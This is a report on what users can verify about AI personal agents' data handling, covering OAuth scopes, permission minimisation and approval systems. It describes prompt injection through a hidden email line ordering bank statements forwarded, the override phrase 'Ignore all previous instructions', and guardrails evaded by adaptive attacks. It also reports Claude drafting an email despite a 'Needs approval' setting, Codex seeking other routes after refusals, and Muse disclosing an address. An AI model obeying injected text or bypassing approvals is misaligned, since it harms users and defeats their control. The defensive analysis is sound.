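# What Can Be Verified About How AI Personal Agents Handle Users' Data

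## How a personal agent uses a person's data

A personal agent is an AI system that reads a person's accounts, such as email, calendar and files, and acts in them on that person's behalf. It can answer a message, book a table or cancel a subscription while the person does something else. To do this, it needs ongoing access to material that most people keep private, and much of the work happens on computers that the person does not own. Users can easily tell whether the agent completed a task, but it is much harder for them to tell where their data went, and much of what the public knows about this comes from the vendors that run the agents.

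Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. It runs on a cloud computer that Meta dedicates to each user, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) lists sending emails, booking appointments and planning travel among its uses. OpenAI launched Dots inside ChatGPT three weeks later. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, each dot can reach more than 4,000 apps and has its own cloud computer, which the user can open and watch. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenClaw, which predates both, is an open-source agent that people usually install on their own machine. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, groups it with Muse and Dots as an agent that retains context and keeps working over time.

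### The path of one errand

Suppose a dental clinic emails a patient to confirm a Tuesday morning check-up, and the patient asks an agent to move it to later in the week.

For the errand to work, the patient must already have connected the mailbox to the agent. During that setup, the mail service showed a consent page, the patient agreed, and the service issued an access token, a digital key that opens the mailbox to the agent within stated limits. A connector, the software that links the agent to an outside service, presents this token whenever the agent needs mail. No message has moved yet, but the mail service has learned which agent the patient uses, and whoever controls the machine that holds the token could use it to open the mailbox. With OpenClaw, that machine is normally the patient's own. Meta keeps the credentials for every connected service on the user's dedicated cloud computer,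 according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), the company's own description of the design. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI’s Dots* that a new dot had only its own computer and asked for access to other tools as tasks required them.

To find the appointment, the model composes a search, perhaps for the word "dentist", and the connector passes it to the mail service. The service returns whatever matches, including the confirmation, last year's bill, a referral with an X-ray attached and a message to a friend about a fear of injections. The agent opens the ones that look relevant. The mail service already held these messages, so the only new information it receives is the search. The larger change is that the agent's computer now holds copies. Muse and Dots run in the cloud, where the vendor could read those copies unless a technical barrier prevents it. Meta's chief executive,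 Mark Zuckerberg, has promised a stricter option "where even Meta can't access the information in your Muse agent", as ABC News reported in September, which implies that Meta could access it in the version then on offer.

The next step is inference, which means running the model on an input, usually on the vendor's servers. The agent's software combines the patient's request, its own standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations and the text of the opened emails into one input and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a further step, such as checking the calendar for free afternoons. The software carries out the step, adds the result to the input and sends it all again. It can therefore send the same email to the model several times during a short errand.

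Encryption protects the email as it crosses the network, but in an ordinary deployment the machines that receive it handle it as readable text. Cohere's *Security Model*, documentation from a company that sells hosted models, lists the infrastructure provider and the operator of the software that serves the model among those who could then read it. The infrastructure provider supplies the physical machines and, without special hardware protection, can read anything in their memory. In Muse, according to Sheasha, a safety service with its own models and classifiers also inspects the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch attacks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model often runs on a remote server even when the software around it runs locally. An OpenClaw user with such a setup keeps the mailbox key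 at home but still sends the text of the emails to a model company.

The agent may also write to memory, the notes about the user that it keeps between conversations. Here it might record the name of the clinic, a preference for afternoons and, from the message to the friend, the fear of injections. A note can remain after the patient deletes the email it came from, and the agent may add it to the input for an unrelated errand months later. Facts can also move between products, since a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory", according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The vendor could read these notes if it has access to the machine that stores them. The patient may have less access than the vendor. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, quotes OpenAI's help pages telling users that they "currently cannot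 view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories".

Throughout the errand, the systems write logs. The mail service can record that a token opened the mailbox at a certain time. The agent's computer can record each step, and the servers that run the model may keep inputs and outputs to trace faults or detect abuse. Muse also sends out telemetry, meaning data about how the system is running. The patient can see part of this record, because Dots have an Activity view that lists what the dot is doing and has done. The companies that keep the rest decide who reads it, and the readers need not be their own employees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* gives an example of such outside readers, though it concerns ordinary chats rather than a dot's working record.

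The outgoing message asks the clinic for Thursday afternoon instead. The clinic's staff read it, and the mail providers on both sides could too. Stanley and colleagues observe that who can read the data depends on the kind of action: saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while sending an email reveals its contents to the mail provider and the recipient. The agent may also include details the clinic doesn't need, such as a job interview on Tuesday that it saw in the patient's calendar.

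The clinic's reply then goes through the same search and inference as the first email, and the data in it can spread further than the patient expects. Stanley and colleagues illustrate this indirect disclosure with an airline check-in. The agent supplies a passport number, the airline repeats it in the confirmation, and the user later asks the agent to email that confirmation to a friend. A clinic's confirmation could expose a date of birth or an insurance number in the same way.

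### How this differs from an ordinary mail app

An ordinary mail app also holds a key to the mailbox, downloads messages and leaves entries in logs. But its programmers decided in advance what data it fetches and where that data goes. Someone who watches the app's network traffic for a week can make a fairly complete list of destinations, and the list will probably still be accurate the week after unless the maker updates the app.

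A week's list is a much poorer guide for a personal agent. The model chooses each step at run time based on the text in its input, so the agent may open different emails and produce different messages when given the same request on two different days. The range of services is also open-ended. Sheasha writes that Muse can build its own connectors for services that Meta's engineers have not integrated. An agent can also read data without being given a request. When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley reports that the dot's connections to the owner's apps are read-only during that time, so it can still read the apps but cannot send messages or change anything through them.

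Because the agent chooses what to do at run time, it can make mistakes, such as messaging the wrong clinic or inventing a detail. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly obeys text in an email, file or web page as an instruction. For example, an attacker might send the patient an email with the subject "Dentist appointment" and a line in white letters on a white background telling any AI assistant to forward recent bank statements to a certain address. A mail app would only display the email. An agent searching for the appointment would put the hidden line into the model's input, along with the patient's request. Both are text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the patient's instructions from the attacker's.

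The vendors acknowledge the problem. In a help-page passage quoted by Xcelcor, OpenAI describes defences that reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". According to Sheasha, Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and tried to limit the damage a successful attack could do. Permission to read mail therefore affects more than the patient's privacy, because anyone who can email the patient can put text in front of the agent and try to influence what it sends out.

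### What "safe data handling" refers to

A company that calls its data handling safe may be referring to what the agent is allowed to do, what the agent actually does, or what the vendor does with the data.

Permissions determine what the agent may do. The token might allow the agent to send mail or only to read it, and a rule might require it to ask before it contacts the clinic. These limits exist in settings and code before the errand begins, so in principle someone can inspect them beforehand. Within those limits, the agent could open one email or the whole folder, and only a record of the actual run can show which it did. Copies, notes and logs may remain after the appointment has moved, and the vendor might delete them, let staff read them or train models on them. Xcelcor reports that on personal ChatGPT plans, a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" determines whether OpenAI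 may use a dot's actions and data from connected apps for training.

A good answer on one of these points is little evidence of a good answer on the others. An agent may have read-only access and open a single email, which its company then stores for years. An agent may also send a patient's dental history to the wrong address even if its company deletes everything within the hour.

People in the early public argument about Muse were addressing different concerns. ABC News cited Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant who objected to the vendor. He would not trust Meta with so much access because of what he considers its poor history of safeguarding user data. Patrick Wardle, co-founder of a nonprofit that works on Apple device security, warned that the access Muse needs could let malware or attackers hijack a user's "digital life". His objection is to how much the agent may do, and it would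 apply even if Meta's conduct were faultless. Zuckerberg pointed to a credential store that keeps passwords and card numbers where Muse cannot read them. This addresses Wardle's concern, at least in part, but not Jarrow's.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims about data handling also differ in who can check them. The vendor shows some to the user, outsiders have tested some, an auditor or a piece of hardware certifies some, and the vendor merely states the rest. Grades therefore apply to individual claims, since a product such as Muse or Dots can have solid evidence for one claim and only the vendor's promise for another.

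The Recent Activity list that Voorhees saw in his dot is an example of evidence shown to the user. A patient could check it for the message to the clinic. Unlike any outside test, the list covers the patient's own case, but the vendor's software compiles it, and a user who sees only the list cannot notice a missing entry. When a different company runs the mailbox, the user can partly check the list against the Sent folder.

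Outside testers can examine parts of a system that users never see. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's Private Inference, a Meta system that runs AI features such as message summaries on users' encrypted messages, before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the firm found several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, and that Meta patched them. Such evidence can become outdated, because the testers examined one version and the vendor can change the software the following week.

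Certification backs a claim with a signature from a person or a device. An auditor can examine a company's controls and sign a report on them. Hardware can provide a signature through remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which software is running in its protected memory. The user's device can refuse to send anything unless the statement matches the expected software. Cohere offers a service built on this general kind of protected hardware, designed to hide prompts and responses even from the operator of the infrastructure. How much either kind of certificate proves depends largely on what the signature covers. Attestation can prove that a certain program is running, but someone must also examine the program to establish that it deletes the patient's emails.

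The remaining claims rest on the vendor's word. OpenAI tells users who sign a dot in to a website through the password manager 1Password: "Your password isn't shown to the AI model." OpenAI is in a position to know, and the statement may well be accurate, but users cannot see where the password goes. The claim's grade does not rise when others repeat it. Xcelcor, which repeats it, compared the names of the relevant settings with OpenAI's help pages but did not try them on an account, so its readers are still relying on OpenAI's word.

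## What connecting an account allows

The dental patient's agent read the clinic's message using tokens that Google issued through OAuth, a standard by which a service gives an outside program limited access to an account, so it did not need the Gmail password. Google checks the token on every request, so the limits hold even if the agent misbehaves or the vendor breaks a promise. Few other steps in the data's path are checked by anyone but the vendor. But the tokens allow much more access than most errands require.

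### From request to revocation

The vendor first registers the agent with Google and receives a client ID, which identifies the program in later requests. The agent then opens a Google address in the user's browser, as Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* describes. The address contains the client ID, a return address for Google's answer and the scopes the agent requests. A scope is a named permission, such as "read all mail". The address also includes a scrambled version of a random secret that the agent has just created and keeps private.

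Google signs the user in and shows a consent screen with the agent's name and a summary of the requested access. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the screen also displays the app's privacy policy and terms of service. The user can refuse everything or, with many apps, grant only some permissions. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* gives the example of a user who lets a productivity app use the calendar but not the mailbox.

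A vendor can remove much of a user's choice over permissions by requiring every permission it requests. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who left a Google permission unticked to go back and choose "Select all". Users can still connect Calendar without Gmail, but they cannot connect Gmail with fewer permissions than ChatGPT requests.

If the user agrees, Google sends an authorization code to the return address. The agent exchanges the code for two tokens and includes its original secret to prove that it made the request, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it. The agent can open the mailbox with the access token for a short time (3,920 seconds in Google's sample response, a little over an hour). When that token expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one. Google's response also lists the scopes the user granted.

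The agent now attaches the access token to each request for mail. Google accepts this token from whoever presents it, so a thief could use a stolen copy until it expires. A stolen refresh token can be useful for much longer. Google lets developers tie the refresh token to a cryptographic key on one device, but access tokens obtained with that refresh token still work for anyone who holds them.

The agent's access expires after an hour, but the agent can renew it without asking the user, even when the user is away, so it can check for the clinic's reply at three in the morning. It does this with a refresh token, which normally lasts until the user revokes it. A forum post, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, quotes an earlier version of Google's documentation, under which a token also stops working after six months without use or, if it includes Gmail scopes, when the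 user changes their password. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client ID and cancels the oldest when an app exceeds that number. If someone registers a private project to connect a self-installed agent and leaves the project in "Testing" status, the refresh token lasts seven days. In some Google products, the user can also set a time limit for access on the consent screen.

The user can end the agent's access at any time in the Google account settings. The agent's software can also ask Google to cancel its tokens. Cancelling an access token also cancels its refresh token.

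### What Gmail's scopes permit

Google sorts Gmail's scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted, and vets apps more strictly when they request wider access. An app that requests restricted scopes must pass a separate verification, plus a security assessment if it stores the data on servers or transmits it. The table lists the five scopes that matter most for a personal agent.

| Scope | What it permits | Google's class |
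|---|---|---|
| Metadata (gmail.metadata) | View labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the body of a message | Restricted |
| Send (gmail.send) | Send email as the user, without reading any | Sensitive |
| Read-only (gmail.readonly) | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| Modify (gmail.modify) | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash | Restricted |
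| Full mail (mail.google.com) | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all email | Restricted |

Google tells developers to request the full mail scope only if their app must delete messages immediately and permanently. But Google's *Restricted Scopes* also puts any use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the older protocols that general-purpose mail programs use, under this scope. An agent that reads Gmail through such a program may therefore need the broadest scope just to read.

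To find the clinic's email and answer it, the agent has to search the mailbox, open a message and send a reply. The metadata scope is not enough for the first two steps, because it excludes message bodies and, according to Google's *Method*, the reference page for Gmail's message-listing call, does not allow search queries. The read-only scope allows searching and opening messages, and the send scope allows replying, so these two are the smallest sufficient set. The modify scope would be enough on its own, but it would also let the agent relabel messages and move them to the trash.

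The agent could work with less access if the patient only wanted to reply "I'll be there" to the clinic's latest message. With the metadata and send scopes, it could list messages in batches of up to 500, compare the sender and subject lines itself, and reply without opening any messages. Google also offers scopes that apply only while the user is interacting with an add-on, a small program that runs inside Gmail. These would suit a "draft a reply" button, but not an agent that searches for the message while the user does something else.

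Even the smallest set of permissions for the patient's errand gives the agent far more access than the errand requires. The agent needs one message, but in a mailbox of 20,000, the read-only scope also lets it read the other 19,999, their attachments and the account's mail settings. The send scope lets it write to any address, although only the clinic needs a reply. Together, the two scopes let the agent leak any message in the mailbox to anyone. The attacker's hidden request for bank statements, described in the previous section, would need no further permission.

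ChatGPT asks for more access than this pair. OpenAI's Chinese-language help page *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式* lists modify as the Gmail scope ChatGPT requests.

### Scope and purpose

No scope on Gmail's list limits an agent to one sender, date range or topic. An agent can filter its searches by sender, date or label, as Google's *Searching for Messages* explains, but it chooses the filters for each search, and the same token works without them. If an agent looked only at the clinic's messages, that limit came from its model or its vendor's software, and Google would have given it the rest too.

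Vendors can add narrower limits in their own software. ChatGPT, for example, can start a task when a Gmail message arrives and restrict that task to certain senders or subjects. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, the usual Gmail scope still applies to such a task. Google therefore enforces only the broad permission, and the user relies on OpenAI's software to enforce the sender or subject limit.

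Google's user data policy allows apps to request access only for approved uses, and Google reserves the right to cut off apps that break the policy. But a token doesn't include a purpose, so Google's servers can't check it when a request arrives. Requests for the clinic's email and for a bank statement can both be valid under the read-only scope.

*Beyond OAuth*, a 2026 paper on authorization for agents, argues that finer scopes would not solve this, because a scope covers an operator, such as "send", whereas a task implies an operation, such as "send this reply to this clinic". The details often emerge only during the task. The patient's reply, for instance, should go to whoever sent the confirmation, and nobody knows that address when the user sees the consent screen. The paper proposes PAuth, a layer that derives the permitted details from the user's request and checks each call against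 them. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call, both on a standard set of agent tasks and in an OpenClaw deployment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead such a system to derive a broader permission than the user intended.

Narrower scopes would still help in some cases. Google Calendar has separate scopes for free and busy times, which would be enough for the agent to find a free afternoon. ChatGPT instead asks for a scope that covers the events themselves, according to its Chinese-language help page. An agent that could read only free and busy times could not mention the patient's job interview to the clinic.

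### Computing the smallest sufficient set

Working out the smallest set of scopes by hand was manageable for one errand in one mailbox, but an agent that connects to many services would need a program to do it. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built one, called MiniScope, that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope computes the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, asks the user for any not yet granted, and then checks every call against what the user granted. It also keeps the real access tokens away from the agent.

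To compare scopes, MiniScope reads each service's public documentation and lists the methods, or types of request, that each scope authorises. If one scope's methods all appear in another's list, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the best total, because several branches of the hierarchy may authorise the same call. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope therefore uses integer linear programming, a technique that here finds the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices that meets a list of conditions:

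- Minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), summed over all scopes v.
- For every call in the plan, require Σ x(v) ≥ 1, summed over the scopes v that cover that call.

Here x(v) is 1 if the program selects scope v and 0 otherwise. Each scope's weight is the number of methods it authorises, although a developer can substitute another measure. A scope covers a call if the documentation lists it for that call or if it is above a listed scope in the hierarchy. When the user has already granted a scope, the program fixes its x(v) at 1 and looks for the additional scopes with the lowest total weight.

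Suppose Gmail's read-only scope authorises 30 methods, send authorises one and modify authorises 50. The patient's plan has three calls: search, open and send. Read-only and send together cover all three calls and authorise 31 methods, while modify covers them but authorises 50, so the program selects read-only and send.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared its choices with those of language models that received the same plan and documentation and had to pick the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83% of cases, and open models in 20 to 34%. In most of their errors, the proprietary models granted too much access. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the time an agent took.

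The team also used the program to compare the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised functions needed. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which OpenAI then presented as read-only, requested scopes that authorised 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and the extra methods included changing and deleting email. Its Calendar connector requested 12 when five would have been enough. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra, but its Google Drive connection included an optional scope for changing and deleting files. These results date from December 2025. Dots can also send email, so read-only access would not be enough for them. The method is still useful because it required no access to either vendor's internal systems.

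MiniScope's definition of "smallest" has weaknesses as a measure of privacy. It adds up the methods in each scope, so methods shared by two scopes are counted twice. If two scopes of 30 methods had 28 in common, their total would be 60, and MiniScope would select a single scope of 50 instead, even though the pair authorises only 32 methods. Counting methods also ignores how much data each method reaches. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading only public events authorises more methods than the general scope for reading events, so MiniScope ranks it as more sensitive, though most users would probably rank them the other way round.

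Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In 3.2% of 2,822 Google tasks, and in about 30% of tasks for Microsoft's equivalent services, at least two sufficient sets were minimal and neither contained the other. For example, an agent that has to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could use either of two scopes. One authorises 286 methods, some of which can change data. The other authorises 565 methods across 27 services, but they can only read data. A program that picks the scope with the fewest methods would choose the one that can change data. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the access. The tasks came from the tables and not from the logs of real agents, so the percentages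 do not measure how often users would face this choice.

Xu also found that newer models are better at this kind of choice than the 2025 results might suggest. Given a list of sufficient sets, six frontier models picked a minimal one in 99% of 1,708 decisions, though this is easier than working out the sets from documentation. Even so, in 22% of decisions another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures.

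A well-chosen set of scopes limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent the injection itself. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting requires a new permission, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. If the instruction were instead to send the reply to a different address, MiniScope would not stop the agent, because the user has already granted permission to send. The paper excludes attacks that stay within the granted scopes.

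### Browser sessions and stored passwords

An agent can also access an account without requesting any scopes from the provider. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that can use connectors and can also click through websites in a visual browser. When someone signs in to a website, the site places a cookie in the browser and treats later requests with that cookie as coming from that person. An agent that controls the browser can then do nearly anything the person could do on the site. In Gmail, it could create a filter or permanently delete messages, which a token limited to the read-only and send scopes would not allow. The site may require the password again before the most sensitive changes, but it has no list of scopes to check the agent's other actions against.

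A stored password also lets the agent's software start a new session when the old one ends. Meta and OpenAI say they hide the password from the model, but this does not limit what the agent can do once the software has signed it in.

Any limits on the session then have to come from the agent's own software. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way for a user to set a permission policy for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The vendor may still make the agent ask before certain actions, but Google does not enforce this. The user therefore relies on a limit that the vendor only promises or shows on its own screen, instead of one that the account provider checks.

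Browser access also makes the provider's records less useful. Google can tell which registered app a token belongs to, but an agent in a signed-in browser looks like the user on another device. The user may see an unfamiliar device or location in the account's list of sessions, but won't see an entry that names the agent and its permissions.

### What the user can check with the account provider

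A user who connects an account through OAuth can check the agent's permissions without relying on its vendor. Google's linked-apps page lists the outside apps with access to the account. Selecting an app and then "See details" shows what it is allowed to access, and the user can also remove that access or report the app there. Outside testers can get more precise information from the address that opens the consent screen, which contains the exact scope names. However, a single app may hold many tokens, and the page doesn't show how many exist or which machines hold them.

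It is harder to find out what the agent did with the access. Gmail lists recent account activity with times, types of access and network addresses. This list may show that something opened the mailbox, but not which messages were read. Reading through the read-only scope also leaves no trace in the mailbox, since the agent cannot mark a message as read. To find out whether the agent opened the message about the fear of injections, a user would have to rely on the vendor's own log.

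Sent messages are easier to check, because they normally appear in Gmail's Sent folder. Granting the agent fewer permissions makes that folder more reliable evidence and also protects the user more. An agent with only the read-only and send scopes cannot remove the copy of a message it sent. With the modify scope it could move the copy to the trash, and with the full mail scope it could delete the copy permanently.

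Revoking access also works best from the provider's side. When the user removes an agent on the linked-apps page, Google stops accepting its tokens, whatever the vendor's software does. Disconnecting in the agent's settings should have the same effect on future access, and the user can check Google's page to see whether the entry is gone. A user with several connected accounts needs to check each one. ChatGPT has accepted more than one Google account at a time since August 28, 2026, according to Notebookcheck, and OpenAI warns that other accounts can stay connected when the user disconnects one. If an agent used a browser session, the user would instead have to sign out of that session and change any password the agent's software stored.

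None of these steps retrieves data that the agent has already taken. Google warns users that a linked app can copy their data to its own servers, that the developer's staff may look at it, and that deleting it may not be quick or automatic. Google does not control those servers. In ChatGPT, disconnecting an app leaves existing conversations, saved files and memories in place, so the vendor may still hold the text of the clinic's email after the token that fetched it has stopped working.

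## How single actions are approved or blocked

The patient's token lets the agent read any message and write to any address, so Google will accept both a reply to the clinic and an email that sends the patient's bank statements to a stranger. Any check that tells the two apart has to run in the agent's own software when the agent proposes the action. The contents of a message also need a check, because no scope stops an agent that may send messages from including a home address. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which led a buyer to his house.

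The software can check a proposed action in three ways. It can ask the user to approve it. It can pass the action to an AI guardrail, a second model that judges whether to allow it. Or it can use deterministic enforcement, a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same case. Products often combine these.

### Asking the user

With an approval prompt, the software pauses before an action, shows the user a description of it and waits for a yes or no. The user decides based on that description and what they remember of the task. This helps because only the patient knows whether the clinic should hear about the job interview. The prompt fails if the description leaves out the detail that matters, or if the user agrees without reading it.

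Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a March figure in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats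 the purpose of working faster.

The respondents do have firm limits. The survey asked which requests they would never grant:

- 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data.
- 58.9% would never grant access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1% would never grant administrator rights on their machine.
- 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, and a further 69.2% said they were less likely to allow this than other requests.

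For everything else, users rely on rough signs of risk. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when access was clearly limited or the agent ran in an isolated environment. Two thirds were less willing when a request did not fit the task. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. One was cautious about deletions and relied on backups.

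The study concerns programming agents, which can usually work without access to a mailbox, so the 58.9% figure does not mean that most people would refuse an email assistant. People probably make decisions about personal agents in a similar way, but treating read-only access as safe is a poor fit for those agents. Read-only access cannot damage a programmer's files, but it can put a message about a fear of injections on the vendor's computers, which is a problem for a patient worried about privacy.

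Evidence of over-granting weakens the argument that frequent prompts help because each one gives the user a chance to stop a mistake before it leaves the machine. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which users who faced too many prompts granted more than they should have. Salerno and colleagues summarise an August 2026 experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The participants explicitly approved most of these overreaching actions when the prompt appeared.

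Frequent prompts can also lead users to turn the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which by default asks before many routine actions. Frustrated users switch to a "Full Access" mode, in which the environment enforces no rules.

The results favour keeping a few prompts for actions that are consequential or hard to undo, such as a first email to a new address. Yan also tested policies that users wrote in advance, and these blocked less overreach than either asking about each action or letting a model review it. Participants set most of these rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions until the agent was about to act.

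Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. One of the interviewed practitioners refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. Codex then stopped asking and tried something else, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach was consistent with the refusals. Similarly, if a user forbids an agent to attach an X-ray to an email, the agent could describe the X-ray in the body. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

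### Letting a second model decide

An AI guardrail receives the proposed action with some context, such as the user's request, the conversation so far or a written policy. It returns a verdict, usually to allow the action, block it or ask the user. Muse's safety service includes models that work in this general way.

Trębacz and colleagues give figures for such a reviewer in Codex, a programming agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit some of them and run commands without asking. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases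 and stopped to ask the user in three.

The snapshot measures interruptions, so it does not show how many of the 713 approvals were right. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on a set of dangerous actions and was satisfied enough to use it internally. The reviewer's 99% approval rate suggests that a high rate, such as the 93% among Claude Code's users, can be compatible with careful review. But the two figures come from different products and sets of actions.

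A guardrail's main weakness is that it is a model, like the agent it checks. If it reads an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, the email may mislead both of them. Keeping untrusted text away from the guardrail reduces this risk but also removes information it may need. Michael and Roesner note that guardrails remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the text until it gets past the guardrail.

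Guardrails can also block legitimate actions. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. Neither wrongly blocked actions nor missed attacks are fully predictable, because a model may judge similar cases differently. A patient who sees a guardrail block one bad email therefore cannot conclude that it will block the next, although an outside tester can estimate how often it fails on a set of attacks.

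### Applying a rule in code

In deterministic enforcement, ordinary code checks the structured parts of an action, such as the tool, the recipient's address and the source of an attachment, against stored rules. If a rule allows the agent to write only to the patient's contacts, the code will block an email to an attacker's unknown address, however persuasive the hidden instruction was, because the code does not interpret the instruction.

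The same rule would block the reply to a clinic that the patient never saved as a contact. It would also let the agent tell a saved clinic about the job interview, because the code checks the address and not whether the clinic needs the information. MiniScope has a similar limit, because it checks the scope and not the recipient. Code can enforce a distinction only if its designers have expressed it in data and someone has written a rule for it.

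This method is the easiest of the three to verify if the vendor publishes the rules and the code. A reviewer can read them, run a case twice and expect the same result. If the vendor keeps them private, outsiders can only test examples.

### What researchers propose and what companies offer

Michael and Roesner surveyed research on systems that let users set their own policies. They began with influential and recent papers, followed the citations to related work and collected 30 candidates. They dropped nine that did not concern agents, applied one policy to all users or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source program without a paper. For each, they recorded how users state a policy, how the system turns it into an internal rule and how it enforces the rule.

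Three aims recur across the 21 systems:

- Twelve try to keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting policies in everyday language or predicting them from the user's request.
- Eleven use a formal specification, meaning that they express the policy in a notation with an exact meaning.
- Twelve enforce the policy deterministically. Michael and Roesner include systems that ask the user in this group, since no model makes the decision.

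None of the 21 systems fully combines low effort, deterministic enforcement and formal specifications. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five enforce policies deterministically and another two use formal specifications. These aims conflict because a model has to interpret an easily written instruction such as "Don't tell my clinic anything it doesn't need to know." Putting a formal label on every email would remove the need for interpretation, but someone would have to attach the labels.

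Two systems come closest to having all three properties. AC4A lets users write policies in everyday language, but it has no formal notation and relies on checks supplied by outside tool makers, and those checks may use AI. Prudentia has formal labels and deterministic enforcement but asks the user too often. Michael and Roesner conclude that a system with all three properties is achievable because other systems already combine two of them. That is plausible, but combining two properties doesn't show that all three can be combined. The hardest part may be turning a loosely worded wish into an exact rule with little work from the user and no errors by a model.

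The survey also found that no project had proved its enforcement code correct, and that only six systems clearly allow users to change or revoke a permission later. Only one system, GAAP, counts the agent's provider among the parties that might misuse the data. The other 20 would not help a user who distrusts Meta or OpenAI itself.

For comparison, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They gave each agent a clean environment and a new account, and connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the experiment. They asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each permission setting. They then revoked the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access. All five products are closed source, so the researchers could observe the agents' behaviour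 but not their internal rules. They ran the tests in late May and early June 2026, before Meta released Muse or OpenAI released Dots, so the results are not direct evidence about either.

The products tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which had no such settings, opened Gmail through the remote browser without asking. Codex had a visible option for automatic review, which was off by default and, once turned on, applied to every tool in the session. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, let old sessions keep their permission to use a folder. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end that access permanently only by using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app.

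The most serious finding was that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though drafts were set to "Needs approval". The other settings for each type of action were "Always allow" and "Blocked". In the browser's technical log, Claude's request included a field marking approval as not required. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

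Creating a draft doesn't send an email, so the direct harm was small. But the displayed setting misled users about a control. A user might have noticed the unexpected draft in Gmail, though finding the cause required repeated tests and checking a log that few people open.

### How GAAP tracks each piece of data

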